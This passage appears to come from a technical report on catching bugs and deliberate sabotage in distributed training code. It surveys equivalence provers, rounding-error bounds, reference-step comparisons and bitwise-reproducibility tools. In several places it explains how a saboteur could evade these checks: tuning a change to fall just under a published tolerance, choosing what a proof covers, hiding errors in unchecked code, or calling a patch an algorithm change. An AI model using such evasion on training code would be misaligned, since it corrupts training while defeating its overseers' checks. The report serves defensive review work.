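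Baruch and colleagues applied this idea to every weight at once. With 20% of the workers corrupt, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, and they also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They assumed honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, which lets corrupt workers estimate the normal variation from their own data.

A patch to a training framework runs on every machine, so it can bias all the updates together. Comparing workers with each other would then reveal nothing, because no unbiased majority is left. But a project can check the patch directly by running the old and new code on the same batch with the same random numbers, whereas a central server cannot check what a worker should have reported. This removes the variation between batches, so only rounding error could mask a change. In the example above, a shift of 10 would be obvious. A patch could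 still act on only some machines, but it would need a condition that selects them, and the comparison would have to include those machines to detect it.

### Collectives with known answers

A reviewer can also test the all-reduce without a model. Each of four GPUs contributes a list with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so the first sends (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second sends (0, 1, 0, 0). The correct sum is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the all-reduce omits the third GPU's list, the result is (1, 1, 0, 1), and if it adds that list twice, the result is (1, 1, 2, 1). Every common floating-point format represents these small whole numbers exactly, so the test needs no tolerance.

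A test in which every GPU sends a 1 is weaker, because the total is still the correct 4 if the code leaves out one GPU and counts another twice. Repeating the longer pattern across arrays of many sizes also matters, because communication software often uses different methods for small and large messages. Similar tests work for other collective operations. For example, if GPUs pass data along a pipeline, each can send its own number and the time step, and the receiver can check both.

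During training, GPUs that should hold the same weights can compare short fingerprints of those weights every few hundred steps, which takes little compute. This detects a GPU that missed an update or started from different weights. It cannot detect a wrong mean that every GPU shares, so the run should also occasionally save each GPU's own gradients so a separate program can recompute the mean.

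## Can formal methods prove that a change leaves the computation the same?

Equivalence checking aims to prove that two programs compute the same function on every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. It fits code review well because many patches to training code are supposed to change only its speed, so the old code can serve as the reference implementation. The value of such a proof depends on what "the same" means.

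### Three meanings of "the same"

Two programs are equal over the real numbers if they would give identical answers on a computer that never rounded. Software can check this by turning each program into an algebraic expression and testing whether the two are equivalent, as (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are. Regrouping a sum doesn't change its exact value, so a legitimate speedup that does this can pass. Multiplying the result by 1.0005 fails the check, although PyTorch's default tolerances for 16-bit formats would accept an error of that size.

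This kind of check ignores number formats. If a patch moves the running total of a sum from fp32 to bf16, the formula stays the same and the proof still succeeds. But adding 4,096 ones gives 4,096 in fp32, while in bf16 the total stops at 256.

Bitwise equality means that the two programs return identical bits on every input, rounding included. Requiring it would expose both the factor of 1.0005 and the move to bf16, but would also reject most legitimate speedups. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) that optimized kernels almost never meet this standard. Bitwise equality is sometimes easy to prove for a patch that only reorganizes code, because the old and new versions may compile to identical machine code.

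A rounding-error bound is a limit on how far a program's result can be from the exact value of a formula. The bound would reveal the move to bf16 because it would become far larger. But a bound calculated for the patched formula would not reveal the factor of 1.0005, because the factor is part of that formula and the program can still evaluate it accurately.

| Patch | Equality over the reals | Bitwise equality | Bound on the new code's rounding error |
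|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies a result by 1.0005 | Fails | Fails | Stays small |
| Moves a long sum from fp32 to bf16 | Holds | Fails | Becomes very large or stops applying |
| Regroups a sum in fp32 | Holds | Usually fails | Stays small |
| Renames variables | Holds | Holds | Stays the same |

Proving equality over the reals and bounding the rounding error therefore work well together. The proof shows that the formula hasn't changed, and the bound limits how far the new code's results can differ from the formula's exact value.

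### Rewriting one computation into another

Term rewriting proves two expressions equal by transforming one into the other using established rules. In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use it to compare a model written for one GPU with a version spread over several. Their tool, Entangle, reads both versions as graphs of operations on arrays.

Suppose the original model multiplies matrix A by matrix B. In the distributed version, one GPU has the left half of A and the top half of B (A₁ and B₁), and another has the remaining halves (A₂ and B₂). Entangle starts with A × B and replaces each matrix with its two halves. A rule for split matrices turns this into (A₁ × B₁) + (A₂ × B₂). The distributed graph contains these two products, one on each GPU, which proves that A × B is the sum of the GPUs' results for all matrices A and B. For example, if A is the row (1, 2) and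 B is a column containing 3 and 4, the GPUs compute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the sum is the correct product, 11.

A wrong rule could make Entangle accept wrong code, so the rules need careful review. The paper prints a simplified rule for joining two arrays along one dimension and then cutting a slice along another, but the printed version swaps the two dimensions. For example, stacking a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) on one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix whose first column is 1, 3, 5, 7, but the printed rule gives 1, 2, 5, 6. The error probably happened when someone simplified the rule for print, and a check of array shapes would catch it, because the printed rule produces a row instead of a column. A wrong rule that preserved the shape would be harder to spot.

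### Searching for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. A developer can prove two programs equal by using the solver to show that no input makes their outputs differ.

The function in the earlier example adds two gradients and leaves its caller to divide by 2. If a patch adds a second division, the solver looks for gradients g₁ and g₂ for which (g₁ + g₂)/2 and (g₁ + g₂)/4 differ. It might return 2 and 0, which give 1 and 0.5. If a patch leaves the result unchanged, no such pair exists, and the solver proves this by showing that the conditions are unsatisfiable.

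Solvers can find boundary cases that random tests almost never reach. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a kernel in attorch, a library written in the GPU language Triton, that should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero. The kernel was correct except at the endpoints, so it returned 0.5 for an input of exactly 0.5. A solver can find that input directly, because "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" give different results only when the two numbers being compared are equal.

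Solvers slow down badly as formulas grow, and a language model has billions of weights. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's single-GPU definition with its plan for training on many GPUs. To keep the formulas small, it splits both versions into matching stages and proves each pair of stages equivalent separately. It also shrinks the arrays, because every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, so a tiny matrix can represent a huge one. The paper proves that, for operations with this kind of repetition, equality at the small size carries over to the full size.

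### Random tests in a finite field

Random testing becomes much more powerful when the arithmetic is exact and wraps around. Modulo 7, for example, only the numbers 0 to 6 exist, and 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. When the modulus p is a prime number, division by anything except zero also works, and the system is called a finite field. Results are never rounded, so comparing them requires no tolerance.

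Two different formulas can still agree by chance. If both are polynomials and their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the probability that a random input makes them agree to

probability of a false match ≤ d/p

Suppose a patch replaces (x + y)² with x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2, so a test on random inputs modulo 7 misses the change with probability at most 2/7, or 28.6%. The actual probability is 26.5%, because the two formulas agree only when x or y is zero, which happens for 13 of the 49 possible pairs. With the prime 2,147,483,647, the bound falls to about one in a billion, and a second independent test reduces it to about one in a billion billion.

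Small scaling errors are easy to see in this arithmetic because it does not keep nearly equal fractions close together. The factor 1.0005, an error of 0.05%, is 2001/2000. Modulo 101, that fraction equals 6, since 6 × 2000 and 2001 both leave a remainder of 82. An input of 10 therefore gives 60 instead of 10.

*Mirage* (2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of tensor programs and checks each candidate by this method. The paper extends the theory from polynomials to a restricted class of tensor programs, for which repeated tests can make the risk of a false match as small as the user likes. Operations outside that class, such as ReLU, need another method. ReLU depends on whether a number is positive, which has no meaning when numbers wrap around.

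The guarantee also depends on random inputs that the patch's author cannot predict. Someone who knew the prime and the inputs in advance could design a difference that is zero for all of those inputs, so a project should choose both at random after the author submits the code.

### Bounding the rounding error

Barring numbers too large or too small for the format, each floating-point operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. The value of u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻²⁴ for fp32 (about 0.00000006) and 2⁻⁸ for bf16 (about 0.004). Matrix multiplication adds up products of numbers. If a kernel adds n products one at a time, each product goes through at most n roundings, and a standard result in numerical analysis combines them into one bound:

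|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), where γₙ = nu / (1 − nu)

For n = 4,096 in fp32, nu is 2⁻¹² and γₙ is about 0.00024, so if all the products are positive, the error is at most about 0.024% of the answer. With a bf16 running total, nu is 16, and the bound no longer applies because the formula requires nu to be less than 1. The result can still be accurate without the bound, but a bf16 running total of 4,096 ones stops at 256, which is 94% too low.

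Changing the order of addition can make the bound useful again. If the kernel adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 13 roundings. In bf16, γ₁₃ is about 0.053. A reviewer therefore needs to know the format of the running total and how the kernel groups the sum.

These bounds describe the worst case. If rounding errors were independent, the typical error in the fp32 sum would be about √4,096 × u, or 0.000004, which is a sixty-fourth of the bound. A small deliberate bias could therefore exceed the typical error and still stay within the bound. The bound also scales with the sum of the products' absolute values, so it can be large even when the products cancel. If half of the 4,096 products are 1 and half are −1, the exact answer is 0 and the bound allows an error of about 1.

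FPTaylor and Gappa calculate such bounds automatically. FPTaylor treats each rounding error as a small unknown and uses a Taylor expansion to estimate its effect on the result. For example, if x, y and z are all between 0 and 1, computing xy + z adds an error of at most u when the product is rounded and at most about 2u when the sum is rounded. The total is at most about 3u, which is 0.00000018 in fp32 and 0.012 in bf16. Gappa tracks the lowest and highest values that each step can produce, and it can output a proof for a separate program to check. Both tools suit short formulas better than the long loops in a GPU kernel, where a general result such as γₙ is more practical.

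### Proofs about distributed training

Lu and colleagues used TrainVerify to verify training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights on 8,192 GPUs and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights on 2,048 GPUs. The proofs cover a whole training step, including the backward pass, and need no GPUs, although the machine that ran them had 1.34 terabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, the framework TrainVerify is built on. TrainVerify detected each one within a minute, in training plans for a smaller model and fewer GPUs.

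TrainVerify does not examine all the code that runs. The code that calculates the gradient's overall size lies outside the graph that nnScaler produces, so Lu and colleagues added equivalent operations by hand. If someone altered the real code, the handwritten version would stay the same and the proof would still succeed. TrainVerify also models the optimizer as a simple update and ignores its internal buffers. It would probably have missed the 19-month DeepSpeed bug, because the GPU added up the gradients correctly and the fault was in copying them to the optimizer's memory.

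Wang and colleagues tested Entangle on nine real bugs, five from ByteDance and four from open-source projects. One was the wrong average in gradient accumulation. Eight of the bugs were already known, and the other, from ByteDance, was discovered using Entangle.

In its basic mode, Entangle checks only whether rearranging or adding the GPUs' outputs could reproduce the original model's outputs. Suppose two GPUs hold gradients of 6 and −4, and a patch removes the all-reduce that should add them. The basic check would still pass because the two numbers can be added to get 2, even though neither GPU has the right value. Users can catch this error by stating what each GPU should hold. Three of the nine bugs involved expectations of this kind, and all three were missing sums across GPUs.

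Most of Entangle's evaluation covered only the forward pass, because PyTorch's graph-capture tool doesn't connect the forward pass to the backward pass. The evaluation also left out data parallelism, because the tool doesn't capture the memory buffers that Megatron-LM uses for it. As a result, the code that averages gradients across GPUs was not checked.

Wang and colleagues found that splitting a model two ways was enough to reveal most bugs. This helps with finding accidental bugs, but a deliberate error could appear only on three or more GPUs, such as sending data to the wrong neighbor in a ring. Entangle was still practical with an eight-way split, so a project can check more than the two-way case.

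Other tools apply similar methods to different comparisons. *TensorRight* (2025) checks the rules a compiler uses to replace one group of operations with another, and it can prove a rule correct for arrays of any size. It verified most of the complex rules in one part of XLA, a machine learning compiler. This approach would suit a patch that adds a rule to a compiler, because one proof covers every model that later uses the rule. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes Scalify, which uses rewriting much as Entangle does.

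### Proofs about GPU kernels

TrainVerify and Entangle assume that each kernel is correct. Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, checks the kernels themselves. It works on PTX, the lowest-level GPU instructions that NVIDIA documents, and both CUDA and Triton code can compile to PTX. Volta runs a kernel with symbols in place of numbers to produce a formula for every output. It also checks for data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first.

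The main example in the Volta paper is softmax. The simple version divides each eˣ by the sum of all of them. FlashAttention's version first subtracts the largest input, M, from every input. This multiplies each exponential by e⁻ᴹ, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Volta proves that the two kernels are equal even though the FlashAttention version updates M as it reads the inputs.

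The same check would also pass a patch that removed the subtraction, because it ignores number formats and equality works in both directions. With that patch, an input of 89 would cause an overflow and ruin the output, because e⁸⁹ is larger than the largest fp32 number. The check would also pass the layer normalization formula that turned a variance of 1 into 0.

Volta requires fixed array sizes and branches that don't depend on the data. It also compares kernels one block of threads at a time, so it can't handle a patch that divides the work among blocks differently. Vu and Tan's tool, Racer, compares complete outputs and supports more kinds of instructions. They ran it on 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of those 76 by the time of the paper.

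Six of the 82 bugs caused errors smaller than the test tolerance. An equality check can find a wrong formula, but it doesn't show whether the error matters. One of the six bugs was in FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, where the code recovers a variance from a stored value that includes a small constant, ε. The code adds ε when it should subtract it, which makes the result too high by 2ε. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the code gets 1.00002. Vu and Tan warn that an error like this can compound over millions of training steps and make training fail. That seems unlikely here, because the kernel uses the value to update a running average, and averaging values that are each 0.00002 too high can't make the average more than 0.00002 too high.

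Volta detected 9 of the 82 bugs, and NVIDIA's memory checker detected 18. This comparison favors Racer, because the set contains only bugs that Racer helped to find and so leaves out any that it misses, such as a harmful change of number format.

Racer proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) correct in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. Each proof applies only to the array sizes and launch settings that Vu and Tan checked, so a kernel could still fail at a size that leaves a partly filled tile. Racer could not check another 499 kernels (20.7%), for reasons including unsupported integer operations and data-dependent branches. If a patch turns a kernel that Racer could check into one that it can't, reviewers should ask why and not treat the missing result as a pass.

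| Tool | What it compares | Reported time | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify, by Lu and colleagues | Single-GPU and multi-GPU training plans | 12 minutes to 9 hours | Kernels, communication libraries and handwritten definitions of operations |
| Entangle, by Wang and colleagues | Single-GPU and multi-GPU graphs | 10 seconds to about 4 minutes | Rewriting rules, captured graphs and the user's description of how inputs are split |
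| Volta, by Driscoll and colleagues | Two kernels, one block of threads at a time | Under 3 minutes | Its model of GPU instructions and NVIDIA's last compilation step |
| Racer, by Vu and Tan | Two kernels, across all blocks | 6 seconds on average for 40 proofs | The same as Volta, plus the algebra software it uses |

None of these tools bounds rounding error, but a short program could cover part of that gap by listing every number format that differs between the old and new versions. A reviewer could then ask the author to justify each difference. The program could read the formats from the graphs that Entangle uses, which already record the format of each array, and from PTX instructions, which specify the formats they use.

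### AI-written proofs

Volta and Racer need no handwritten proof, but they work only on code that meets their assumptions. For other code, someone traditionally had to write a proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, whose checker verifies every step. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a compiler proved correct in Rocq, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

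AI has made such proofs far less work to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a 13-million-line Lean proof produced in 11 days. On a smaller scale, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says verifying the mathematics behind its VEIL system took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it.

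Nobody has to trust the author of such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI model makes things up while writing the proof. The same reasoning applies to a proof from a malicious contributor, provided that it proves the right statement.

Few of the proofs for the 123 libraries are about numerical results. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof could rule out a use-after-free like the ones in the Linux kernel experiment, but it would not detect a missing factor of 2, because code that returns 3 instead of 6 can still use memory correctly.

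Memory safety is also easier to specify. The rule against reading freed memory applies to almost every program, whereas numerical correctness requires a formula for each operation. *ProofWright* (2025), which used AI to help verify CUDA kernels, proved 74% of the kernels in one benchmark free of memory and threading errors. It proved only 14 kernels fully correct, all of them simple ones in which each thread computes one output.

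For many patches, the old code can supply the missing formula. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that much new work on large programs only transforms existing features, so the specification of the new code follows from that of the old. Its system automatically generates the theorem to be proved and checks AI-written translations and proofs against it. The same approach could work when the author of a patch to a training framework claims that it leaves the results unchanged, and it would prevent the author from choosing what to prove.

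### What a proof leaves out

The easiest way for a saboteur to get around a proof is to choose what it proves. For example, a valid proof that two kernels agree for all array sizes divisible by 128 does not cover any size that needs padding. A mistake in Succinct's trusted definitions accidentally weakened a theorem, and Succinct's developers found most of their problems only after building a tool to audit the proofs. Reviewers of a verified patch should therefore spend their time on the theorem, its conditions and its definitions. TrainVerify needs the same care, because users can give it a list of deliberate approximations to replace with the exact computation before checking, and the proof does not cover anything on that list.

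Formal checks can also miss changes to random operations. If a checker treats a dropout mask as an ordinary input, it can prove that the old and new code agree for every mask. The proof doesn't involve the probability of keeping a value, so a change in that probability from 0.9 to 0.8 would pass even if the scale wasn't corrected to match. A project would still need a statistical test or a check of the code that draws the mask.

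Errors can also come from software that the proof doesn't cover. Volta and Racer verify code only as far as PTX, which NVIDIA's software then translates into machine code. TrainVerify assumes that the library that carries data between GPUs is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random testing of a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a proof language.

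Checkers grow as they support more code. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) reports that adding features for modern kernels increased the code that Volta's users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and that each new instruction can introduce a mistake. Without those features, kernels would have been limited to ones the original Volta could verify, which were much less competitive in speed. A patch to a checker therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as a patch to a kernel.

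### When the computation is supposed to change

Some patches, such as a new optimizer or a different rule for clipping gradients, are meant to change the results, so an equality proof would correctly fail. A saboteur might describe a patch as an improvement to the algorithm so that reviewers expect the proof to fail.

A project can still prove some properties of such a patch. If the new clipping rule is optional, the author can prove that nothing changes when the option is off, which protects everyone who doesn't use it. For the new behavior, a second person can write a slow, simple version from the published formula, and a checker can compare the fast version with it. An implementation in another framework could also serve as the reference. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that compares versions of the same model across frameworks and derives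 new rewriting rules during the comparison. These comparisons can show that the code matches its formula, but experiments are needed to determine whether the formula trains a good model.

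## Can a training step be checked against a trusted reference?

A proof covers only the code that its checker can read. To check the rest, a project can run one real training step in both its own code and a reference implementation, using the same starting weights, examples and random numbers. A separate program then compares each layer's output, each gradient and the updated weights. This can expose an error in a kernel, the compiler or the communication between GPUs, provided the error occurs in that step.

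The comparison must include these intermediate values because the loss can be right when the gradient is wrong, as in the one-weight model, where the gradient is missing a factor of 2.

### Matching numbers across GPUs

*TTrace* applies this method to Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine. The reference runs on one GPU and the code under test runs on several, so they store the same numbers in different places. A user writes a short description of how the framework splits each array and adds fewer than ten lines of code. TTrace then gives each array an identifier based on the training step, batch, layer and kind of value. It reassembles the pieces and compares arrays that have the same identifier. Its developers presented a later version, nnTrace, at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

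Even layer numbers need translating. Suppose a model has eight layers, numbered from 0, and two GPUs each hold two groups of two layers. The first GPU holds layers 0 and 1 as one group and layers 4 and 5 as the other, but it numbers each group from 0. Layer 0 of its second group is therefore layer 4 in the reference.

Reassembling the pieces can reveal a bug before any comparison with the reference. The pieces should cover the whole array without overlapping, and copies on different GPUs should match. If a patch removed the all-reduce from the one-weight model, one GPU would hold a gradient of 6 and the other −4, and TTrace would report the mismatch.

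### A threshold for each array

TTrace compares two arrays by relative error, which is the size of their difference divided by the size of the reference array. An array's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared elements. If the reference gradient is (3, 4), its size is 5. A tested gradient of (3, 4.1) differs by 0.1, so the relative error is 0.1 / 5 = 2%.

TTrace runs the reference twice to find out how much error is normal. In the second run, it randomly changes the inputs by about one machine epsilon, a measure of a format's relative precision. For bf16, this is 0.4% or 0.8%, depending on the definition. The change imitates a difference in rounding, and the gap between the two runs shows how much each layer amplifies it. The error thresholds come only from the reference, so noisier results from a patch don't loosen them.

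*TTrace* also argues theoretically that rounding errors stay small. Under its assumptions, the error in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The bound on gradients is weaker because it grows by a constant factor at each layer. Over 128 layers, a factor of 1.01 multiplies the error by up to 3.6, and a factor of 1.05 by up to about 500. Measured errors in a 128-layer GPT model stayed near machine epsilon.

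The theory assumes freshly initialized weights. The attention failures described earlier developed only after thousands of training steps, so a project should also do the comparison with weights saved partway through a real training run.

The 14 bugs that TTrace detected fall into three groups:

| Type of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 8 | Scaling the loss incorrectly when GPUs process different examples |
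| Wrong communication | 4 | Exchanging fp8 data among the wrong group of GPUs |
| Missing communication | 2 | Failing to synchronize layer normalization weights |

Eleven of the fourteen bugs were already known. The researchers found the other three by trying different combinations of parallelism on the latest releases, and NVIDIA confirmed them. One appeared only when two kinds of parallelism were on at once.

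In one of the known bugs, the code looked up the wrong word vectors when the table of vectors was split across GPUs. The loss stayed so close to normal that a 3% gap took more than 4,000 iterations and 6 hours 40 minutes to appear. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, using a single iteration.

In the two cases the paper plots, the bugs caused errors of around 100 times machine epsilon. In bf16 that is roughly 40% to 80% of the array's magnitude, so almost any sensible threshold would have caught them. A saboteur would presumably aim for a much smaller error.

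In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran TTrace on 20 bugs from production training at ByteDance, and it flagged 11. It missed bugs that corrupted only a few numbers, because the errors were smaller than its thresholds. The test did not quite match TTrace's intended use, because only four of the 20 cases could run on a single GPU and the researchers had to supply a different kind of reference for the rest.

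### Sixty-one problems at Amazon

Amazon uses a broader system of this kind before its teams train newly released models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's separate checks on the training data, the loading and saving of weights, the gradients, the optimizer and the finished model. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three frameworks and five models.

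| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prepared incorrectly | 12 | 11 | Training skipped the token that ends a reply |
| Layers failed when split across GPUs or run by another kernel | 14 | 6 | Some gradients were eight times too large |
| Optimizer updates lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Most sampled weights did not change |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost its step count |
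| Converting the model's files altered it | 10 | 5 | Loading swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices |
| Failures at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | The run used up its memory on long texts |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | One exchange between GPUs never finished |

Comparison with a reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems before any other check did. At least 16 of the 32 occurred in runs that passed a test for stable training from start to finish. The run with the swapped matrices, for example, passed even though its loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, because the test checks only for stable training and the loss did fall.

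However, only six of the 29 came from comparing gradients. The other 23 came from simpler checks on things like text, saved files and optimizer updates, most of which have one exact right answer. The 29 are therefore good evidence for checking each part of a run separately, but weaker evidence about subtle changes to arithmetic.

Some normalization weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, received gradients eight times too large when eight GPUs shared each layer. Every GPU already held the correct total, but the code then added the eight totals together, so a correct gradient of 3 would become 24. A test on one GPU would miss this error. The harm may have been limited, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but the relative error of (24 − 3) / 3 = 7, or 700%, is easy to detect.

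An error in the gradient for some weights could be easier to overlook when that gradient is combined with others. Wen and colleagues calculate one relative error for each component of the model, such as all the attention weights together. If the affected gradient made up 0.5% of the size of the attention gradient, and its error were 7 times its own size, the error for the whole component would be 7 × 0.5% = 3.5%. TTrace avoids this dilution by comparing each array separately.

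In the other case, AdamW, a variant of Adam, was updating bf16 weights directly at a step size of 0.000005. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values, while the loss looked normal. The changes were so small that they were lost when the weights were rounded to bf16, which fp32 master weights prevent. At that step size, only weights smaller than about 0.002 would change.

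Counting how many weights changed reveals this problem immediately. Comparing gradients would miss it because the gradients are correct, and comparing the new weights might miss it too, because each unchanged weight is the bf16 number nearest to the correct result.

### Four times the noise floor

To check gradients, Wen and colleagues train for one step on the first few layers of the released model, using its real weights. They repeat this with different settings and text lengths. The reference is the model's published code from Hugging Face, running in fp32 on a CPU. For each component, they calculate the relative error

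s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the framework, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the double bars denote the size of an array. The component fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

F₁ and F₂ together estimate the noise floor. F₁ is the relative difference between two runs of the framework with the same settings, so it covers variation between runs. F₂ is the relative difference between the reference in bf16 and in fp32, so it covers the effect of low precision.

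Suppose F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01. The limit is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so a gradient that deviates by 3% passes. If ordinary rounding adds an unrelated error of 1%, the combined error rises only to √(0.03² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.032, which is still below the limit.

Measurements on three models and three frameworks give some support for setting the threshold at four times the noise floor. Runs with no known defect reached up to 3.44 times the floor, so a much lower threshold would have caused false alarms. The smallest defect that failed the check measured 4.35 times the floor. But any defect below 4 would have passed and gone uncounted, so these results don't show that real defects are always large enough to fail.

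This matters more for sabotage than for accidents, because a saboteur who knows the rule can run the check in private and adjust a change until it passes. Amazon plans to release the system as open source, which will help many honest developers but also let anyone test changes this way. Neither *TTrace* nor *Plumbline* measures how much damage an error just inside its limits could do over a long training run.

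Keeping the rule secret would be a weak defense, but a project can add stricter comparisons, such as comparing the new code with the old code on the same GPUs. If a patch is not supposed to change the arithmetic, only F₁ is relevant and the limit falls to 4 × 0.002 = 0.008, or 0.8%, so a 3% deviation clearly fails. If a legitimate patch rounds differently, both versions might be about 1% from the exact gradient in unrelated directions. They would then differ by about 1.4%, so a 3% difference would still need an explanation.

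Another check is to find the factor that best scales the reference gradient to match the tested one. Random rounding errors largely cancel over millions of weights, leaving the factor close to 1, while a uniform 3% increase gives 1.03. Adam would mostly cancel an increase that applied everywhere, so the project should calculate the factor separately for different kinds of text. A factor of 1.03 for long texts and 1 for short ones would mean that the code gives long texts too much influence.

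F₁ also needs protection because, unlike TTrace's thresholds, it comes from the framework under test. If a patch made results vary by 2% from run to run, F₁ would rise to 0.02 and the limit would double to 0.08. Measuring F₁ on the pre-patch code prevents the patch from raising the limit, and reviewers should treat a rise in F₁ as a finding in itself.

Wen and colleagues have a good safeguard for cases where a limit could hide a fault. Their system plants that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. A project could use the same technique to report the smallest error each check would detect. Comparisons that can't be completed count as inconclusive, never as a pass.

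Checking a training step takes little enough time and hardware to be practical during code review. In one investigation, a check on long texts took about three minutes on one machine, and Amazon's machines have eight GPUs each.

### Requiring identical bits

A stricter approach is to remove the noise so that no tolerance is needed. If a training step is bitwise reproducible, repeating it gives exactly the same bits. Any difference after a patch must then come from the patch.

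Zhou and colleagues do this when comparing runs by fixing everything that can legitimately vary: the random seeds, the data order, the kernels, and the order in which GPUs combine their numbers. They do not fix thread timing, because a correct kernel should give the same answer whichever thread finishes first. Their tool, OpGuard, records a short fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each operation and later finds the first operation where the two runs differ.

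One bug that OpGuard found caused only a tiny difference in the loss. In a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, the loss matched that of a correct run exactly up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 it differed by 0.00001, on a loss of more than 4. The cause was a race condition in a PyTorch kernel that computes gradients for word vectors, and it had corrupted only a few numbers. The bug had been in PyTorch for seven years. Engineers had searched for five days without finding it, and OpGuard led them to it in about 15 minutes.

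The method suits code review because the two runs don't have to use identical software. Zhou and colleagues matched runs from versions several commits apart, runs with an added memory-saving feature, and runs from different frameworks. ByteDance's teams use OpGuard to check changes to scheduling and to how GPUs share the work.

OpGuard's fingerprints were designed to catch accidental changes. OpGuard combines the bits of all the numbers in an array with XOR, which ignores order, so if two numbers swapped places, the fingerprint might stay the same until a later operation used them. To detect tampering, a project could instead use a cryptographic hash that depends on each number's position.

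Recording the fingerprints makes training take 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in the usual mode and about 1.8 to 1.95 times as long when OpGuard covers every operation. This slowdown is serious for a long run but minor for a few test steps.

### The price of reproducible kernels

A kernel that changes its order of addition with the batch size can give different results even when the seeds are fixed. Thinking Machines addressed this in 2025 with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, a reviewer could rerun one example from a large batch on its own and expect the same outputs. Weight gradients add up contributions from the whole batch, so checking them still requires the same examples in the same order.

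The number of GPUs can also change the result. Suppose we add 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bf16. One GPU adding from left to right gets 256, because each 1 rounds away. If two GPUs each add one pair and then combine their results, they get 256 + 2 = 258. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by always adding in the same tree of pairs, so one GPU also gets 258. With kernels that do this, a single-GPU reference could match a multi-GPU run exactly.

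Most measurements of the slowdown come from software that runs finished models. Reinforcement learning also uses this software to generate answers during training. In Thinking Machines' test, the batch-invariant kernels increased running time by 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a system for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that work, which also made two separate reinforcement learning runs produce identical curves.

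The slowdown can be much larger under other loads. *Detent* (2026) measured SGLang's deterministic mode at 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time per token, and vLLM's at 2.83 to 10.3 times. Detent itself runs at nearly normal speed. The paper found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the software only has to stop the batch from influencing which kernel it picks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic kernels for both training and inference with "minimal performance overhead".

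If a slow deterministic mode used only for testing replaces the fast kernels with others, the test will miss any error in the fast kernels. Projects that always train in deterministic mode, as DeepSeek's kernels are meant to allow, don't have this problem. Other projects should also compare the fast mode with the reference, using a tolerance.

### Optimizations that change the bits

Most legitimate speedups change the bits, and rejecting them all would mean giving up a lot of speed.

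He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *ForgeTrain*. They had AI agents write training software from scratch, each version for one model and one type of hardware. Before the agents could optimize a version, it had to match a trusted framework, such as Megatron-LM, bit for bit. The comparison covered layer outputs, gradients and the optimizer's state, as well as rare events such as a gradient too large for its number format. When one version passed, it ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agents could then fuse operations and reorder sums as long as training quality did not get worse, and the seven finished versions ran 4.7% to 33.2% faster than the frameworks they had been checked against.

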